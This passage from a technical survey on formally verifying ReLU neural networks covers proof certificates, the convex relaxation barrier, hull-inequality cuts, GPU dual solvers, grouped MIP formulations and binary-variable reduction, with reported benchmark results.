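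For the three-neuron network, we can add the assumption that a counterexample exists, $-a + 0.5\,x_2 \le -0.1$. Adding half of each of the two inequalities above to this inequality cancels every variable and leaves $0 \le -0.1$, a contradiction. The vector of multipliers, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 1)$, is a Farkas certificate. A program can check it by multiplying and adding fractions, without trusting the solver. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes exact checks of this kind for learned cuts and bound propagation as well.

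If the search has branched, the proof is a tree. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes trees that follow the verifier's search and have a Farkas vector at each leaf. Any bounds derived along the way have separate proofs, and the removal of neuron $c$, for example, would need one. A counterexample does not need such a proof. To save effort, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) verifies a smaller, abstract version of the network and adds a proof that this version covers the original's behaviour.

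Checking a proof is much simpler than solving the original problem, but the checker can also be subject to floating-point errors. Marabou, a widely used verifier, can produce proofs for several piecewise-linear activations, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that its built-in checker also computes in floating point. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports on the first checker for neural network verification that has been formally proved correct.

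Even a perfect certificate applies only to the network in exact arithmetic, so it rules out errors in the verifier but doesn't account for rounding in the deployed network. Safe bounds can account for it if the verifier also allows for every one of those rounding errors. The guarantee then applies only to one implementation, and Jia and Rinard warn that switching to Winograd convolution or lower-precision hardware can invalidate it.

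They also propose changing the network so that rounding errors no longer matter. Suppose all activations are multiples of $s_0$ and all weights are multiples of $s_1$, with binarised networks as the extreme case. If the biases are multiples of $s_0 s_1$, every exact weighted sum is too. If no implementation is wrong by more than $E$, and $s_0 s_1 > 2E$, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of $s_0 s_1$ recovers the exact value. The deployed network and the verified one then agree, whatever the order of the operations.

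## Hull inequalities without integer variables

An incomplete verifier doesn't branch, so it needs no phase variables, only a convex relaxation of each neuron that leads to a good dual bound. Many incomplete verifiers use the triangle relaxation or a looser one. In 2019, Salman and colleagues showed that all of these face the same limit, which they called the *convex relaxation barrier*. A year later, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues got past it by using the ideal formulation's hull inequalities with $z$ eliminated.

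### The convex relaxation barrier

The barrier applies to verifiers that relax a network layer by layer. Such a verifier keeps the affine equation for each pre-activation value $v$ and replaces the activation $y = \sigma(v)$ with

$$\underline{\sigma}(v) \le y \le \overline{\sigma}(v), \qquad l \le v \le u,$$

where $\underline{\sigma}$ is a convex function below the activation and $\overline{\sigma}$ is a concave function above it. It then solves the resulting convex problem or loosens it further to save time. The tightest such pair of functions gives the convex hull of the pairs $(v, y)$, which for an unstable ReLU is the triangle. So for given bounds $l$ and $u$, no verifier of this kind can get a better dual bound for a ReLU network than the linear program with a triangle at every unstable neuron.

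This limit applies to several seemingly different methods. Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly carry linear bounds through the network without an LP solver. Others solve the dual of the relaxed problem, but Salman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the dual has the same optimum as the relaxation.

The dual of the original problem gives the same bound, even though that problem still contains the true activations. Once every constraint has a multiplier, the only task left at each neuron is to maximise a linear function over the pairs $(v, y)$, and a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull.

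To measure how much the barrier matters, Salman and colleagues computed the best bound it permits. They used linear programs to find the tightest $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron, then solved one more program for each wrong class. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster with 1,000 nodes.

The table shows some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. The percentages are bounds on the *robust error*, the share of test images that the network misclassifies either as they are or after some allowed perturbation. An attack gives a lower bound, a relaxation gives an upper bound, and the MIP solver gives both.

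| Training method | $\varepsilon$ | Attack | MIP solver | Best triangle LP | Fast dual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With dual bounds from the relaxation | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The ranges arise because the MIP solver had an hour per image and did not always finish. For the network trained on adversarial images, it proved that the robust error is at most 34.37%. Therefore, on at least 27% of the test images, the network is robust but the best triangle LP failed to prove it. That LP improved on the fast method by only about ten percentage points.

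The barrier matters much less for the network in the last row, whose training favoured weights for which the relaxation is tight. Salman and colleagues therefore note that a loose relaxation can still be useful for training.

They also estimated the smallest adversarial perturbation for ten images per network. On normally and adversarially trained MNIST networks, the smallest perturbation an attack found was 1.5 to 5 times the radius they could certify. Some of this gap may exist because the attack can miss smaller perturbations.

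All of these verifiers relax the activation as a function of $v$ alone, so, like big-M, they give the same bounds on the activation for all inputs with the same $v$. The hull over all inputs instead relaxes the affine function and the activation together. This relaxation is still convex and still handles one neuron at a time.

### Eliminating z from the hull inequalities

The ideal formulation has one upper bound on $y$ for each subset $I$ of the inputs. Collecting the terms in $z$ gives

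$$y \;\le\; \sum_{i \in I} w_i (x_i - \breve L_i) + \ell(I)\, z, \qquad \ell(I) = M^+ - \sum_{i \in I} \omega_i ,$$

where $\omega_i$ is again the largest change that input $i$ can cause in the pre-activation value. The number $\ell(I)$ is the pre-activation value at the corner of the box where the inputs in $I$ are at their unfavourable ends and the others are at their favourable ends. It is $M^+$ when $I$ is empty and $M^-$ when $I$ contains every input. Adding an input with a nonzero weight to $I$ always lowers it.

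To eliminate $z$, we combine an inequality whose coefficient $\ell(I)$ is nonnegative with one whose coefficient is negative. Theorem 1 of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues implies that it is enough to combine subsets that differ by a single input $h$. Let

$$\mathcal{J} = \big\{ (I, h) : \ell(I) \ge 0,\;\; \ell(I \cup \{h\}) < 0 \big\},$$

where $I$ contains only inputs with nonzero weights. If the neuron is unstable, the convex hull of its graph consists of the points that satisfy $L \le x \le U$, $y \ge 0$, $y \ge f(x)$ and

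$$y \;\le\; \sum_{i \in I} w_i (x_i - \breve L_i) + \ell(I)\, \frac{x_h - \breve L_h}{\breve U_h - \breve L_h} \qquad \text{for every } (I, h) \in \mathcal{J}.$$

The fraction is the relative position $\lambda_h$ of input $h$ between its unfavourable and favourable ends. It has simply taken the place of $z$.

A single input's position can replace $z$ because of the sum of minima from the section on the ideal formulation,

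$$y \;\le\; M^- z + \sum_i \omega_i \min\{\lambda_i, z\}.$$

In the hull, the upper bound on $y$ is the maximum of the right-hand side over $z \in [0,1]$. At a given $z$, the slope of the right-hand side is $M^-$ plus the sum of $\omega_i$ over the inputs with $\lambda_i$ above $z$. This slope equals $\ell(I)$, where $I$ is the set of inputs with $\lambda_i$ below $z$. The slope is positive at first and negative at the end, so the maximum is at $z = \lambda_h$, where $h$ is the input at which the slope becomes negative. Substituting $z = \lambda_h$ gives the inequality for $(I, h)$.

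The same argument gives a separation rule:

1. Sort the inputs with nonzero weights by $\lambda_i$, smallest first.
2. Add them to $I$ in this order while $\ell(I)$ stays nonnegative. The first input that would make it negative is $h$.
3. If $y$ exceeds the right-hand side for this pair, return the inequality. Otherwise, the point violates none of the upper bounds.

Sorting $n$ inputs takes time proportional to $n \log n$. A weighted-median algorithm finds $h$ without a full sort, in time proportional to $n$.

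For the neuron $x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$ on the unit square, the values are $\ell(\emptyset) = 0.5$, $\ell(\{1\}) = \ell(\{2\}) = -0.5$ and $\ell(\{1,2\}) = -1.5$. Only the empty set has a nonnegative value, so $\mathcal{J}$ consists of the pairs $(\emptyset, 1)$ and $(\emptyset, 2)$. Their inequalities are $y \le 0.5\,x_1$ and $y \le 0.5\,x_2$, which we already know describe the upper side of the hull.

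The earlier three-input neuron, $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 1$, illustrates the sorting rule. At the same input $x = (0.2, 0.1, 0.9)$, the relative positions are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, so input 1 comes first, and $\ell(\{1\}) = 0$ is still nonnegative. Adding input 2 lowers $\ell$ to −1, so $h = 2$ and the bound is $y \le 2x_1 = 0.4$. The triangle relaxation allows $y$ to be as large as 1.1 at this input.

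Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also give a geometric proof. They cut the unit cube into simplices, one for each order in which the coordinates can be sorted, and interpolate the neuron's output linearly on each simplex. In the two-input example, the simplices are the two triangles on either side of the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$. At the corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ of one triangle, the neuron outputs 0, 0 and 0.5, and the plane through these points is $y = 0.5\,x_2$.

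The upper side of the hull is the lowest of these planes at each point, because the neuron's output is *supermodular* as a function of which inputs are at their favourable ends. This means that switching one input to its favourable end raises the output at least as much when more of the others are already at theirs. The argument works for any convex activation, but the resulting description can need as many as $n!$ inequalities, although for the ReLU many of the planes coincide.

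### How many inequalities remain

Each pair in $\mathcal{J}$ corresponds to an edge of the box along which the pre-activation value changes sign. At one end of the edge, the inputs in $I$ and input $h$ are unfavourable and the value is negative. At the other end, $h$ is favourable and the value is not. With $d$ nonzero weights, the number of such edges satisfies

$$d \;\le\; |\mathcal{J}| \;\le\; \Big\lceil \frac d2 \Big\rceil \binom{d}{\lceil d/2 \rceil},$$

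and some neurons attain each limit.

Eliminating $z$ can therefore make the description either much shorter or somewhat longer. The neuron $x_1 + \cdots + x_{100} - 0.5$ on the unit box has $2^{100}$ upper bounds with $z$, all of them facets, but only 100 without it. If the bias is −50 instead, there are about $5 \times 10^{30}$ without $z$, roughly four times $2^{100}$. A verifier still has to add the inequalities as needed.

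The LP bound is the same with or without the integer variables, because the ideal formulation's relaxation projects onto this hull. Since separation is fast, the ellipsoid method can solve the relaxation of a whole network, with one such hull per neuron, in polynomial time.

### Choosing inequalities with an LP or by propagation

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two incomplete verifiers from the theorem. Both go through the network layer by layer, bounding every pre-activation value and then the differences between the scores.

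*OptC2V* (C2V stands for "Cut-to-Verify") computes each bound by solving linear programs (LPs). It first solves the LP with triangle relaxations. It then applies the separation rule at the optimum to every earlier neuron, adds the most violated inequality for each, and solves again. After three rounds, it keeps the bound and discards the added inequalities before computing the next bound.

*FastC2V* avoids the LP solver. It builds on DeepPoly, which keeps one linear upper bound and one lower bound for each neuron. The upper bound is the sloping side of the triangle. The lower bound is either $y \ge 0$ or $y \ge v$, whichever leaves the smaller area.

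To bound an expression from above, DeepPoly works backwards from the last layer, replacing each neuron with its upper bound if its coefficient is positive and its lower bound if it is negative. When only the network's inputs are left, the expression is a linear function over a box, which is trivial to maximise.

The three-neuron network from the previous section shows what FastC2V adds. With $b = x_2$ and $c = 0$, the objective was $a - 0.5\,x_2 - 0.1$.

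1. Replacing $a$ with $\tfrac14(x_1 + x_2)$ gives $\tfrac14 x_1 - \tfrac14 x_2 - 0.1$. The maximum is 0.15, at $(1, 0)$, which does not prove the claim.
2. A forward pass from this input treats the bounds just used as equations, which gives $a = 0.25$.
3. The separation rule finds that this point violates $a \le 0.5\,x_2$.
4. FastC2V replaces the old upper bound on $a$ with this one and repeats the backward pass. The objective is now at most −0.1, which proves the claim.

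In general, the improvement is only partial. In a worked example with four ReLUs from Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, DeepPoly bounds the output by 4 and FastC2V by 3.83, while the true maximum is 3.

The replacement can also loosen the bound, because the new inequality is not tighter everywhere. At $(0, 1)$ it allows $a = 0.5$, but the triangle allows only 0.25. FastC2V therefore returns the better of the two bounds. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found that further iterations didn't help, and they suspect this trade-off is the reason. OptC2V avoids this problem because it adds inequalities without removing any.

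### Results against the triangle

The experiments used seven networks and the first 1,000 test images for each, except those the network misclassified. The table gives the number of images verified and the average time per image for two MNIST networks. The first, 6x100, is fully connected, with hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, and was tested with $\varepsilon = 0.026$. The second is a small convolutional network, tested with $\varepsilon = 0.12$.

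| Method | 6x100: verified | Time (s) | Convolutional: verified | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 0.7 | 162 | 0.9 |
| FastC2V | 279 | 8.7 | 274 | 5.3 |
| Triangle LP | 201 | 50.5 | 242 | 23.1 |
| OptC2V | 429 | 136.7 | 436 | 55.4 |
| kPoly | 441 | – | 347 | – |
| Upper bound | 842 | – | 746 | – |

The upper bound is the number of images for which a gradient attack found no counterexample. On 6x100, OptC2V verified more than twice as many images as the triangle LP, but it left 413 images undecided.

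FastC2V verified more images than the triangle LP on six of the seven networks and was faster on all seven. It keeps only two inequalities per neuron, yet it usually beat the best possible result under the barrier. The exception was a convolutional network with about 48,000 neurons, where FastC2V verified 691 images and the triangle LP verified 743. FastC2V is not guaranteed to beat the triangle LP, since it may drop the triangle's upper bound.

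The figures for kPoly, which relaxes several neurons jointly, come from its own 2019 paper. That paper reports average times between 40 seconds and 8 minutes, which may not be comparable. OptC2V verified more images than kPoly on five of the seven networks.

These results are from 2020 and come from deliberately simple implementations that processed neurons one at a time on a CPU. For the convolutional networks, very small weights made the linear programs numerically unstable, so Tjandraatmadja and colleagues set weights and computed bounds below $10^{-5}$ to zero. They acknowledge that this solves an approximate problem, so the images verified by LP for these networks do not strictly come with a proof for the original network.

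OptC2V is also slow on deeper networks, taking almost an hour per image on one with eight hidden layers of 200 ReLUs. The triangle LP alone took 47 minutes, so most of that time wasn't due to the hull inequalities.

### Dual solvers for graphics processors

*Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* replaces the LP solver with two methods that run on graphics processors (GPUs). Both keep $z$ as a continuous variable between 0 and 1 and work on the dual problem, where each inequality has a dual value that sets the penalty for violating it. As with the safe bounds of the previous section, any nonnegative dual values give a valid bound, so either method can stop at any time.

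For fixed Lagrange multipliers, the only remaining constraints are the bounds on individual variables and the limits on the network's input. Each hidden neuron's variables therefore take their lower or upper bounds, depending on the signs of their coefficients. The solver then raises the multipliers of the inequalities that this point violates and lowers those of the inequalities that hold with slack. These steps consist mostly of the same matrix operations as running the network, which GPUs do quickly for whole layers at once.

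The dual problem is difficult because it has exponentially many variables. The first method, *Active Set*, starts with only the dual variables for the big-M inequalities. At regular intervals, it applies the linear-time separation rule to the current point and adds the dual variable for each neuron's most violated inequality.

In the three-neuron network, the best big-M bound of 0.15 comes from multipliers of $\tfrac34$ on $a \le 0.5z$ and $\tfrac14$ on $a \le x_1 + x_2 - 1.5z$. With these multipliers, $a$ and $z$ drop out of the objective, so the solver may set $a = 0.5$ and $z = 1$ at the input $(1, 0)$. The separation rule then gives the inequality $a \le x_2 - 0.5z$. Multipliers of $\tfrac12$ on this inequality and $\tfrac12$ on $a \le 0.5z$ give a bound of −0.1.

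The point that the rule separated isn't the LP's optimum, which has $a = 0.25$ and $z = 0.5$. Even optimal dual multipliers need not lead to an optimal point of the LP, so there is little reason to wait for them to converge before adding inequalities.

Active Set needs more memory and more time per step as it adds dual variables. *Saddle Point*, the second method, avoids this by never storing the individual dual variables. They affect the bound only through a few weighted sums, whose total size is proportional to that of the network. The method is a variant of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. Each step takes a weighted average of the current dual variables and a new set in which at most one hull inequality per neuron has a nonzero dual variable. Separation finds that inequality, and the solver updates the sums directly.

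The algorithm requires a cap on the sum of the dual variables at each neuron. If the cap is too low, the solver can't reach the relaxation's best bound, but the bound it finds is still valid.

Convolutional layers need special code. A convolution normally applies the same filter at every position, but the subset $I$ can differ from neuron to neuron, so the filter has to change as it moves across the image.

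The main comparison used a small, normally trained CIFAR-10 network with $\varepsilon = 5/255$ and 2,567 test images. Active Set, after 600 steps on one GPU, gave better bounds on average than Gurobi with one hull inequality per neuron, in about a twentieth of the time. Part of the speedup comes from the GPU, since Gurobi ran on four CPU cores, but Active Set also gave better bounds in less time on a CPU. Gurobi was limited to one inequality per neuron because solving the LP repeatedly took too long, so the comparison doesn't show how close either method came to the full relaxation.

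With few steps, Active Set gave better average bounds than Saddle Point. The difference shrank with more steps, and starting Saddle Point from the result of a short Active Set run gave the best average bounds in the same running time.

Tighter bounds take longer to compute, and branch and bound may not need them if a few splits are enough. The paper starts with a faster solver and switches to a tighter one when the predicted reduction in subproblems is large enough. Suppose the bound must improve by 1.0 and each split improves it by 0.1. The faster solver then needs about ten levels of splits, or 2,047 subproblems in a full tree. If the tighter solver's bound is better by 0.3, seven levels and 255 subproblems are enough. Switching reduces the total time if the tighter solver takes less than eight times as long per subproblem.

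The paper reports large gains in complete verification over both Anderson and colleagues' cutting planes and earlier dual solvers, on CIFAR-10 networks with 3,172 ReLUs or about twice as many. However, all the properties in the benchmark are true, and its creators tuned each $\varepsilon$ to make the proof difficult for a verifier that computes its bounds with Gurobi. This favours tight relaxations, so the gains are probably smaller on easier properties.

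## Formulations between big-M and the convex hull

A MIP solver's running time is the number of subproblems multiplied by the average time for each. A tighter formulation usually reduces the number of subproblems but makes each one take longer, so the solver can be slower overall. Kim and Luedtke's hull cuts, for example, tightened the relaxation of some binarised networks but slowed the solver down.

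One cause of the extra time per subproblem is that the extended formulation adds a copy of every input for every neuron. Kronqvist, Misener and Tsay (2022), in *P-split formulations*, tried a convex-hull formulation on MNIST networks with only two hidden layers of 50 neurons. Gurobi took more than five minutes to get past the first subproblem.

Hull cuts need no extra variables, but the solver has to re-solve the current linear program after adding them, and each cut enlarges the linear programs of later subproblems. The separation rule is fast for one neuron, but a callback may run it for thousands of neurons at thousands of subproblems.

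Hull cuts can also interact with the solver's other techniques. Anderson and colleagues switched off Gurobi's own cuts when they tested hull cuts. In *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021) found that switching off Gurobi's cuts sped up big-M on some verification problems and slowed it down on others. They also note that Gurobi preprocesses a hull inequality added before the solve, so it may have a different effect from the same inequality added by a callback.

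### How often to add cuts

According to Tsay and colleagues, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) got the best balance between tightening and computation by adding cuts at fewer than 0.025% of subproblems (one in 4,000).

Even if hull cuts are added infrequently, the approach may not scale to large networks. In a 2021 presentation, Tsay and colleagues cite *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* for the objection that generating these cuts during the search does not scale well. That paper's Gurobi version adds at most one hull inequality per neuron, before any branching.

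Tsay and colleagues tested this version too, with mixed results. They first used Gurobi to find the exact maximum difference between two scores, with a limit on the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Adding the cuts to big-M increased the number of problems solved in five of eight test sets and reduced it in two. In the most favourable case, a convolutional MNIST network, the number solved rose from 68 to 91 out of 100.

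They then asked only for the sign of the maximum, with a limit on each pixel. Here the cuts reduced the number of problems solved in seven of eight test sets and left it unchanged in the other. On one convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the number solved fell from 98 to 80. The mean time on problems that all the compared methods solved rose from 67 to 599 seconds.

### Grouping the inputs

Tsay and colleagues build some hull inequalities into the formulation from the start instead of adding them during the search. They divide a neuron's inputs into groups and apply Balas's construction to the weighted sum of each group rather than to the individual inputs.

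Take a neuron with four inputs between 0 and 1 and

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 - 3,$$

so that the pre-activation value lies between −3 and 1. Put the first two inputs in one group and the last two in the other. The group sums are $s_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $s_2 = x_3 + x_4$, each between 0 and 2, and the neuron's output depends only on them.

Now split each sum into a part $p_n$ for the active phase and a part $q_n$ for the inactive phase, so that $s_n = p_n + q_n$. As in the extended formulation, each part has to be 0 when its phase is switched off:

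$$0 \le p_n \le 2z, \qquad 0 \le q_n \le 2(1-z).$$

The active parts determine the output, $y = p_1 + p_2 - 3z \ge 0$. The inactive parts must give a pre-activation value of at most zero, so $q_1 + q_2 - 3(1-z) \le 0$. Substituting $q_n = s_n - p_n$ turns this last condition into $y \ge f(x)$ and leaves

$$y = p_1 + p_2 - 3z, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge f(x),$$

$$0 \le p_1 \le 2z, \qquad 0 \le x_1 + x_2 - p_1 \le 2(1-z),$$

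$$0 \le p_2 \le 2z, \qquad 0 \le x_3 + x_4 - p_2 \le 2(1-z).$$

Compared with big-M, the neuron has two extra continuous variables, with eight inequalities to bound them. It still has a single 0-1 variable.

To compare the relaxation with the earlier ones, we can eliminate $p_1$ and $p_2$. The output is largest when both are as large as possible, which gives

$$y \;\le\; \min\{x_1 + x_2,\, 2z\} + \min\{x_3 + x_4,\, 2z\} - 3z.$$

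Written as linear inequalities, this is

$$y \le z, \qquad y \le x_1 + x_2 - z, \qquad y \le x_3 + x_4 - z, \qquad y \le x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 - 3z.$$

These are the four of the 16 upper bounds in the ideal formulation whose subset $I$ is a union of whole groups. Big-M has only the first and the last.

At the input $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, the neuron outputs 0, but big-M allows $y = 0.5$ with $z = 0.5$. The third inequality rules this out because its right-hand side is −0.5. At $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, both group sums are 1, and the grouped formulation allows $y = 0.5$, as big-M does. The ideal formulation excludes this point with $y \le x_2 + x_4 - z$, which the grouped formulation lacks because the inequality's subset takes only one input from each group.

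For a general neuron with groups $S_1, \ldots, S_N$, the same steps give

$$y \;\le\; M^- z + \sum_{n=1}^{N} \min\Big\{ \sum_{i \in S_n} \omega_i \lambda_i,\; \sum_{i \in S_n} \omega_i z \Big\},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is again the relative position of input $i$ and $\omega_i$ the largest change it can cause. With one group, this is the big-M bound. With one group per input, it is the sum of minima from the ideal formulation. For the four-input neuron, the sizes are:

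| Groups | Extra variables | Inequalities bounding them | Upper bounds on $y$ after elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equivalent to big-M) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 (the hull) | 4 | 16 | 16 |

In general, $N$ groups need $N$ extra variables and $4N$ inequalities, or $2^N$ upper bounds without the extra variables. With two groups per neuron, the earlier example with 784 pixels and two hidden layers of 100 neurons has 1,384 continuous variables, compared with 984 for big-M and 89,384 for the extended formulation.

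Tsay and colleagues prove that splitting a group makes the relaxation strictly tighter. Two groupings with the same number of groups may not be comparable. For instance, if we pair input 1 with input 3 and input 2 with input 4, the relaxation excludes the false output at $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ but allows the one at $(1, 1, 0, 0)$.

A grouped formulation can also be tighter in places than the convex hull over the box, because a group's bounds can be tighter than those the box implies. If a later neuron in the toy network takes $a$ and $b$ as one group, with weights of 1, the formulation can use the LP bound $a + b \le 4$ as the group's upper limit instead of the 8 implied by the box.

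### Choosing the groups

The number of possible groupings is huge, so Tsay and colleagues use simple rules based on the weights. Their *equal-size* rule sorts the weights and cuts the sorted list into $N$ parts of equal length, so each group has similar weights. Their *equal-range* rule instead cuts the range of weight values into equal intervals and treats the smallest and largest 5% of weights separately.

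The argument for grouping similar weights isn't conclusive. Their example has four inputs between 0 and 1, with weights 1, 1, 100 and 100. If the two heavy inputs share a group, the relaxation can treat one at 1 and the other at 0 as if both were at 0.5. The formula above then gives an upper limit on $y$ up to 50.5 higher than the ideal formulation does. If each heavy input shares a group with a light one instead, the difference is always less than 2.

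Tsay and colleagues acknowledge that mixed groups can work better in small examples. They expect a different result when a neuron has hundreds of inputs and only a few groups, because the important inputs probably outnumber the groups.

Their experiments on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons support this. Both rules solved more problems than random groups or groups built to mix large and small weights. With tightened bounds, big-M also outperformed the random and mixed groups, which did worse as the number of groups increased.

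This may be because the equal-size rule sorts by signed weight, so using two groups roughly separates the negative weights from the positive ones. If a layer's outputs tend to rise together, inputs with positive weights move towards their favourable ends while inputs with negative weights move away from theirs. The relaxation loses accuracy when a group contains both positive and negative weights.

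### Do a few groups speed up the search?

Tsay and colleagues ran the experiments in Gurobi 9.1 on normally trained networks, with a limit of one hour per problem. Besides finding the exact maximum or its sign, they looked for the smallest sum of pixel changes that produces a given wrong class. Each entry below gives the number of problems solved and the mean time in seconds on the problems that all three formulations solved. Every row except the last is out of 100 problems.

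| Task and network | Big-M | 2 groups | 4 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, MNIST, two layers of 100 | 38 (1,587) | 59 (588) | 48 (1,085) |
| Maximum, CIFAR-10, two layers of 100 | 62 (1,982) | 69 (1,083) | 85 (753) |
| Sign, MNIST, convolutional, 1,852 neurons | 30 (633) | 52 (140) | 42 (282) |
| Sign, CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4,852 neurons | 40 (744) | 72 (176) | 35 (1,041) |
| Smallest perturbation, MNIST, two layers of 50 | 52 (675) | 93 (151) | 89 (167) |

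(The first two rows limit the sum of the pixel changes to 5. The next two limit each pixel's change to 0.075 and 0.010.)

The formulation with two groups beat big-M in every row, by a large margin in most. The formulation with four groups has a tighter relaxation, but it beat the one with two groups only on the CIFAR-10 network with two layers of 100 neurons, and it did worse than big-M on the larger convolutional network.

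On the MNIST network in the first row, using more groups reduced the number of problems solved. The solver solved 45 problems with five groups, 31 with ten and 22 with twenty, so it solved fewer with the two tightest formulations than with big-M. On the CIFAR-10 network in the second row, performance began to decline at about seven groups.

Tsay and colleagues solved fewer problems when they repeated the MNIST test with the equivalent formulations that list all $2^N$ upper bounds instead of using extra variables. The number solved fell from 59 to 41 with two groups and from 45 to 7 with five. With twenty groups, each neuron would have needed about a million inequalities, and the computer could not build the model.

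Bound tightening also takes more computation with more groups. With $N$ groups, Tsay and colleagues solved $2N + 2$ linear programs per neuron (six for two groups, ten for four), each limited to five seconds. The programs within a layer are independent, so they could run in parallel.

Adding hull cuts to the grouped formulations helped at some frequencies, but the formulations often did as well without them. At most frequencies, big-M with cuts was still the slowest. All these comparisons are between MIP formulations in the same solver, so they don't show how a grouped formulation would compare with verifiers that compute bounds on GPUs.

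### P-split formulations

Grouping also works for problems other than neural networks. Kronqvist, Misener and Tsay first presented it for general problems in *Between steps* (2021). They consider a *disjunction*, a condition that at least one of several sets of constraints must hold. For a ReLU, the alternatives are the active and inactive phases. In clustering, they are the clusters a data point could belong to.

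Suppose alternative $l$ requires $\sum_i h_{i,l}(x_i) \le b_l$, where each $h_{i,l}$ is a convex function of one variable. A *P-split formulation* divides the variables into $P$ groups $I_1, \ldots, I_P$ and gives each partial sum a variable of its own:

$$\sum_{i \in I_s} h_{i,l}(x_i) \le \alpha_s^l \quad \text{for every group } s \text{ and alternative } l.$$

These constraints apply whichever alternative holds. Alternative $l$ is then left with only the linear condition $\alpha_1^l + \cdots + \alpha_P^l \le b_l$ and lower and upper bounds on the new variables. Balas's construction gives the convex hull of these linear alternatives.

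With $K$ alternatives and $P$ groups, the formulation adds at most $P(K^2 + K)$ continuous variables, regardless of the number of original variables. For example, two alternatives and four groups add at most 24. A ReLU needs fewer because both of its phases involve the same sums.

Kronqvist and colleagues tested these formulations on 320 problems with a 30-minute limit. One set of problems involved dividing 20 points with 32 coordinates each into two clusters. The big-M formulation never finished within the limit on this set. The convex hull formulation took 61 seconds and 112 subproblems on average. A P-split formulation with two coordinates per group took 3.6 seconds and 127 subproblems, so each of its subproblems took roughly a twentieth as long as one from the convex hull formulation.

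Part of that speedup is specific to curved constraints. The hull formulation for clustering needs second-order cone constraints, whereas the P-split formulation has only linear and convex quadratic ones. However, a P-split formulation of a curved problem may remain looser than the hull even with one variable per group.

For ReLU networks, small values of $P$ tended to work best. Kronqvist and colleagues took MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 50 or 75 neurons and searched for sparse images that maximise a chosen digit's score. Each first-layer neuron has 784 inputs, so a full split is very large. The second-layer bounds are also loose, so even a hull formulation of every neuron can give a weak relaxation of the network.

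### Removing binary variables

All of these formulations keep one 0-1 variable per unstable neuron. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, try to reduce that number. (The name stands for "Sign-Absolute Reformulation Theory".)

Suppose a solver maximises an expression in which the output $y$ of a neuron in the last hidden layer has a negative coefficient. At the optimum, $y$ is as small as the constraints $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge v$ allow, which is exactly $\max\{0, v\}$. The neuron therefore needs neither upper bounds nor a phase variable, but it needs both if the coefficient is positive. Xu and colleagues derive this by writing the ReLU as $(v + |v|)/2$ and using a 1987 result on minimising sums of absolute values.

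To compute both a lower and an upper bound on a later value, a verifier solves two maximisation problems. Each neuron in the preceding layer has a negative coefficient in one problem and a positive coefficient in the other, so it needs a phase variable in only one of them. This is the 50% reduction that Xu and colleagues claim.

For a single query, the reduction depends on the signs of the objective's coefficients. Verifying the toy network meant maximising $a + b - 5$, where both coefficients are positive, so the method removes neither phase variable. It would remove both when computing an upper bound on the network's output, $-a - b$.

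Earlier layers keep all their phase variables, so in a network with five hidden layers of 100 unstable neurons, computing both an upper and a lower bound on an output would take about 10% fewer phase variables in total. Xu and colleagues' verifier, LayerABS, makes more use of the idea by treating each layer as the last one while it bounds the next. Tighter bounds on the next layer can show that later neurons are stable, which removes their phase variables too.

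Removing the phase variable for the affected neurons prevents the solver from wasting time branching on a variable whose value doesn't affect the answer. It doesn't tighten the relaxation, because the LP relaxation of big-M already allows $y = \max\{0, v\}$, which is the best value for the objective.

Xu and colleagues also claim that no complete encoding can use fewer 0-1 variables than theirs unless P = NP. This seems too strong. An encoding with 10% fewer would still leave exponentially many combinations, so its existence would not by itself imply P = NP. Particular networks can certainly need fewer. To minimise $\max\{0, a - 1\}$ with $a = \max\{0, x\}$, it is enough to minimise $c$ subject to

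$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge x, \qquad c \ge 0, \qquad c \ge a - 1.$$

Neither neuron needs a phase variable, although $a$ belongs to an earlier layer.

Another claim is that the worst-case amount of computation is lowest when the unstable neurons have equal numbers of positive and negative outgoing weights, but Xu and colleagues say they have no empirical evidence that such networks are easier to verify.

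Their own tests of the encoding used 100 images for each of ten networks, with a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. SART solved one to six more images per network than a standard MIP encoding. Its mean time was 1.8% to 23.5% lower, counting unsolved images at the time limit. On seven hard images with a limit of 20,000 seconds, SART was faster every time, by 21% to 61%.

The standard encoding in this comparison may be weak because Xu and colleagues write it with the single constant $M = \max\{|l|, |u|\}$. In Tjeng and colleagues' tests, MIPVerify was far slower with this constant than with separate bounds. SART uses the same constant for its remaining phase variables, so the comparison is fair, but the gain could differ with separate bounds.

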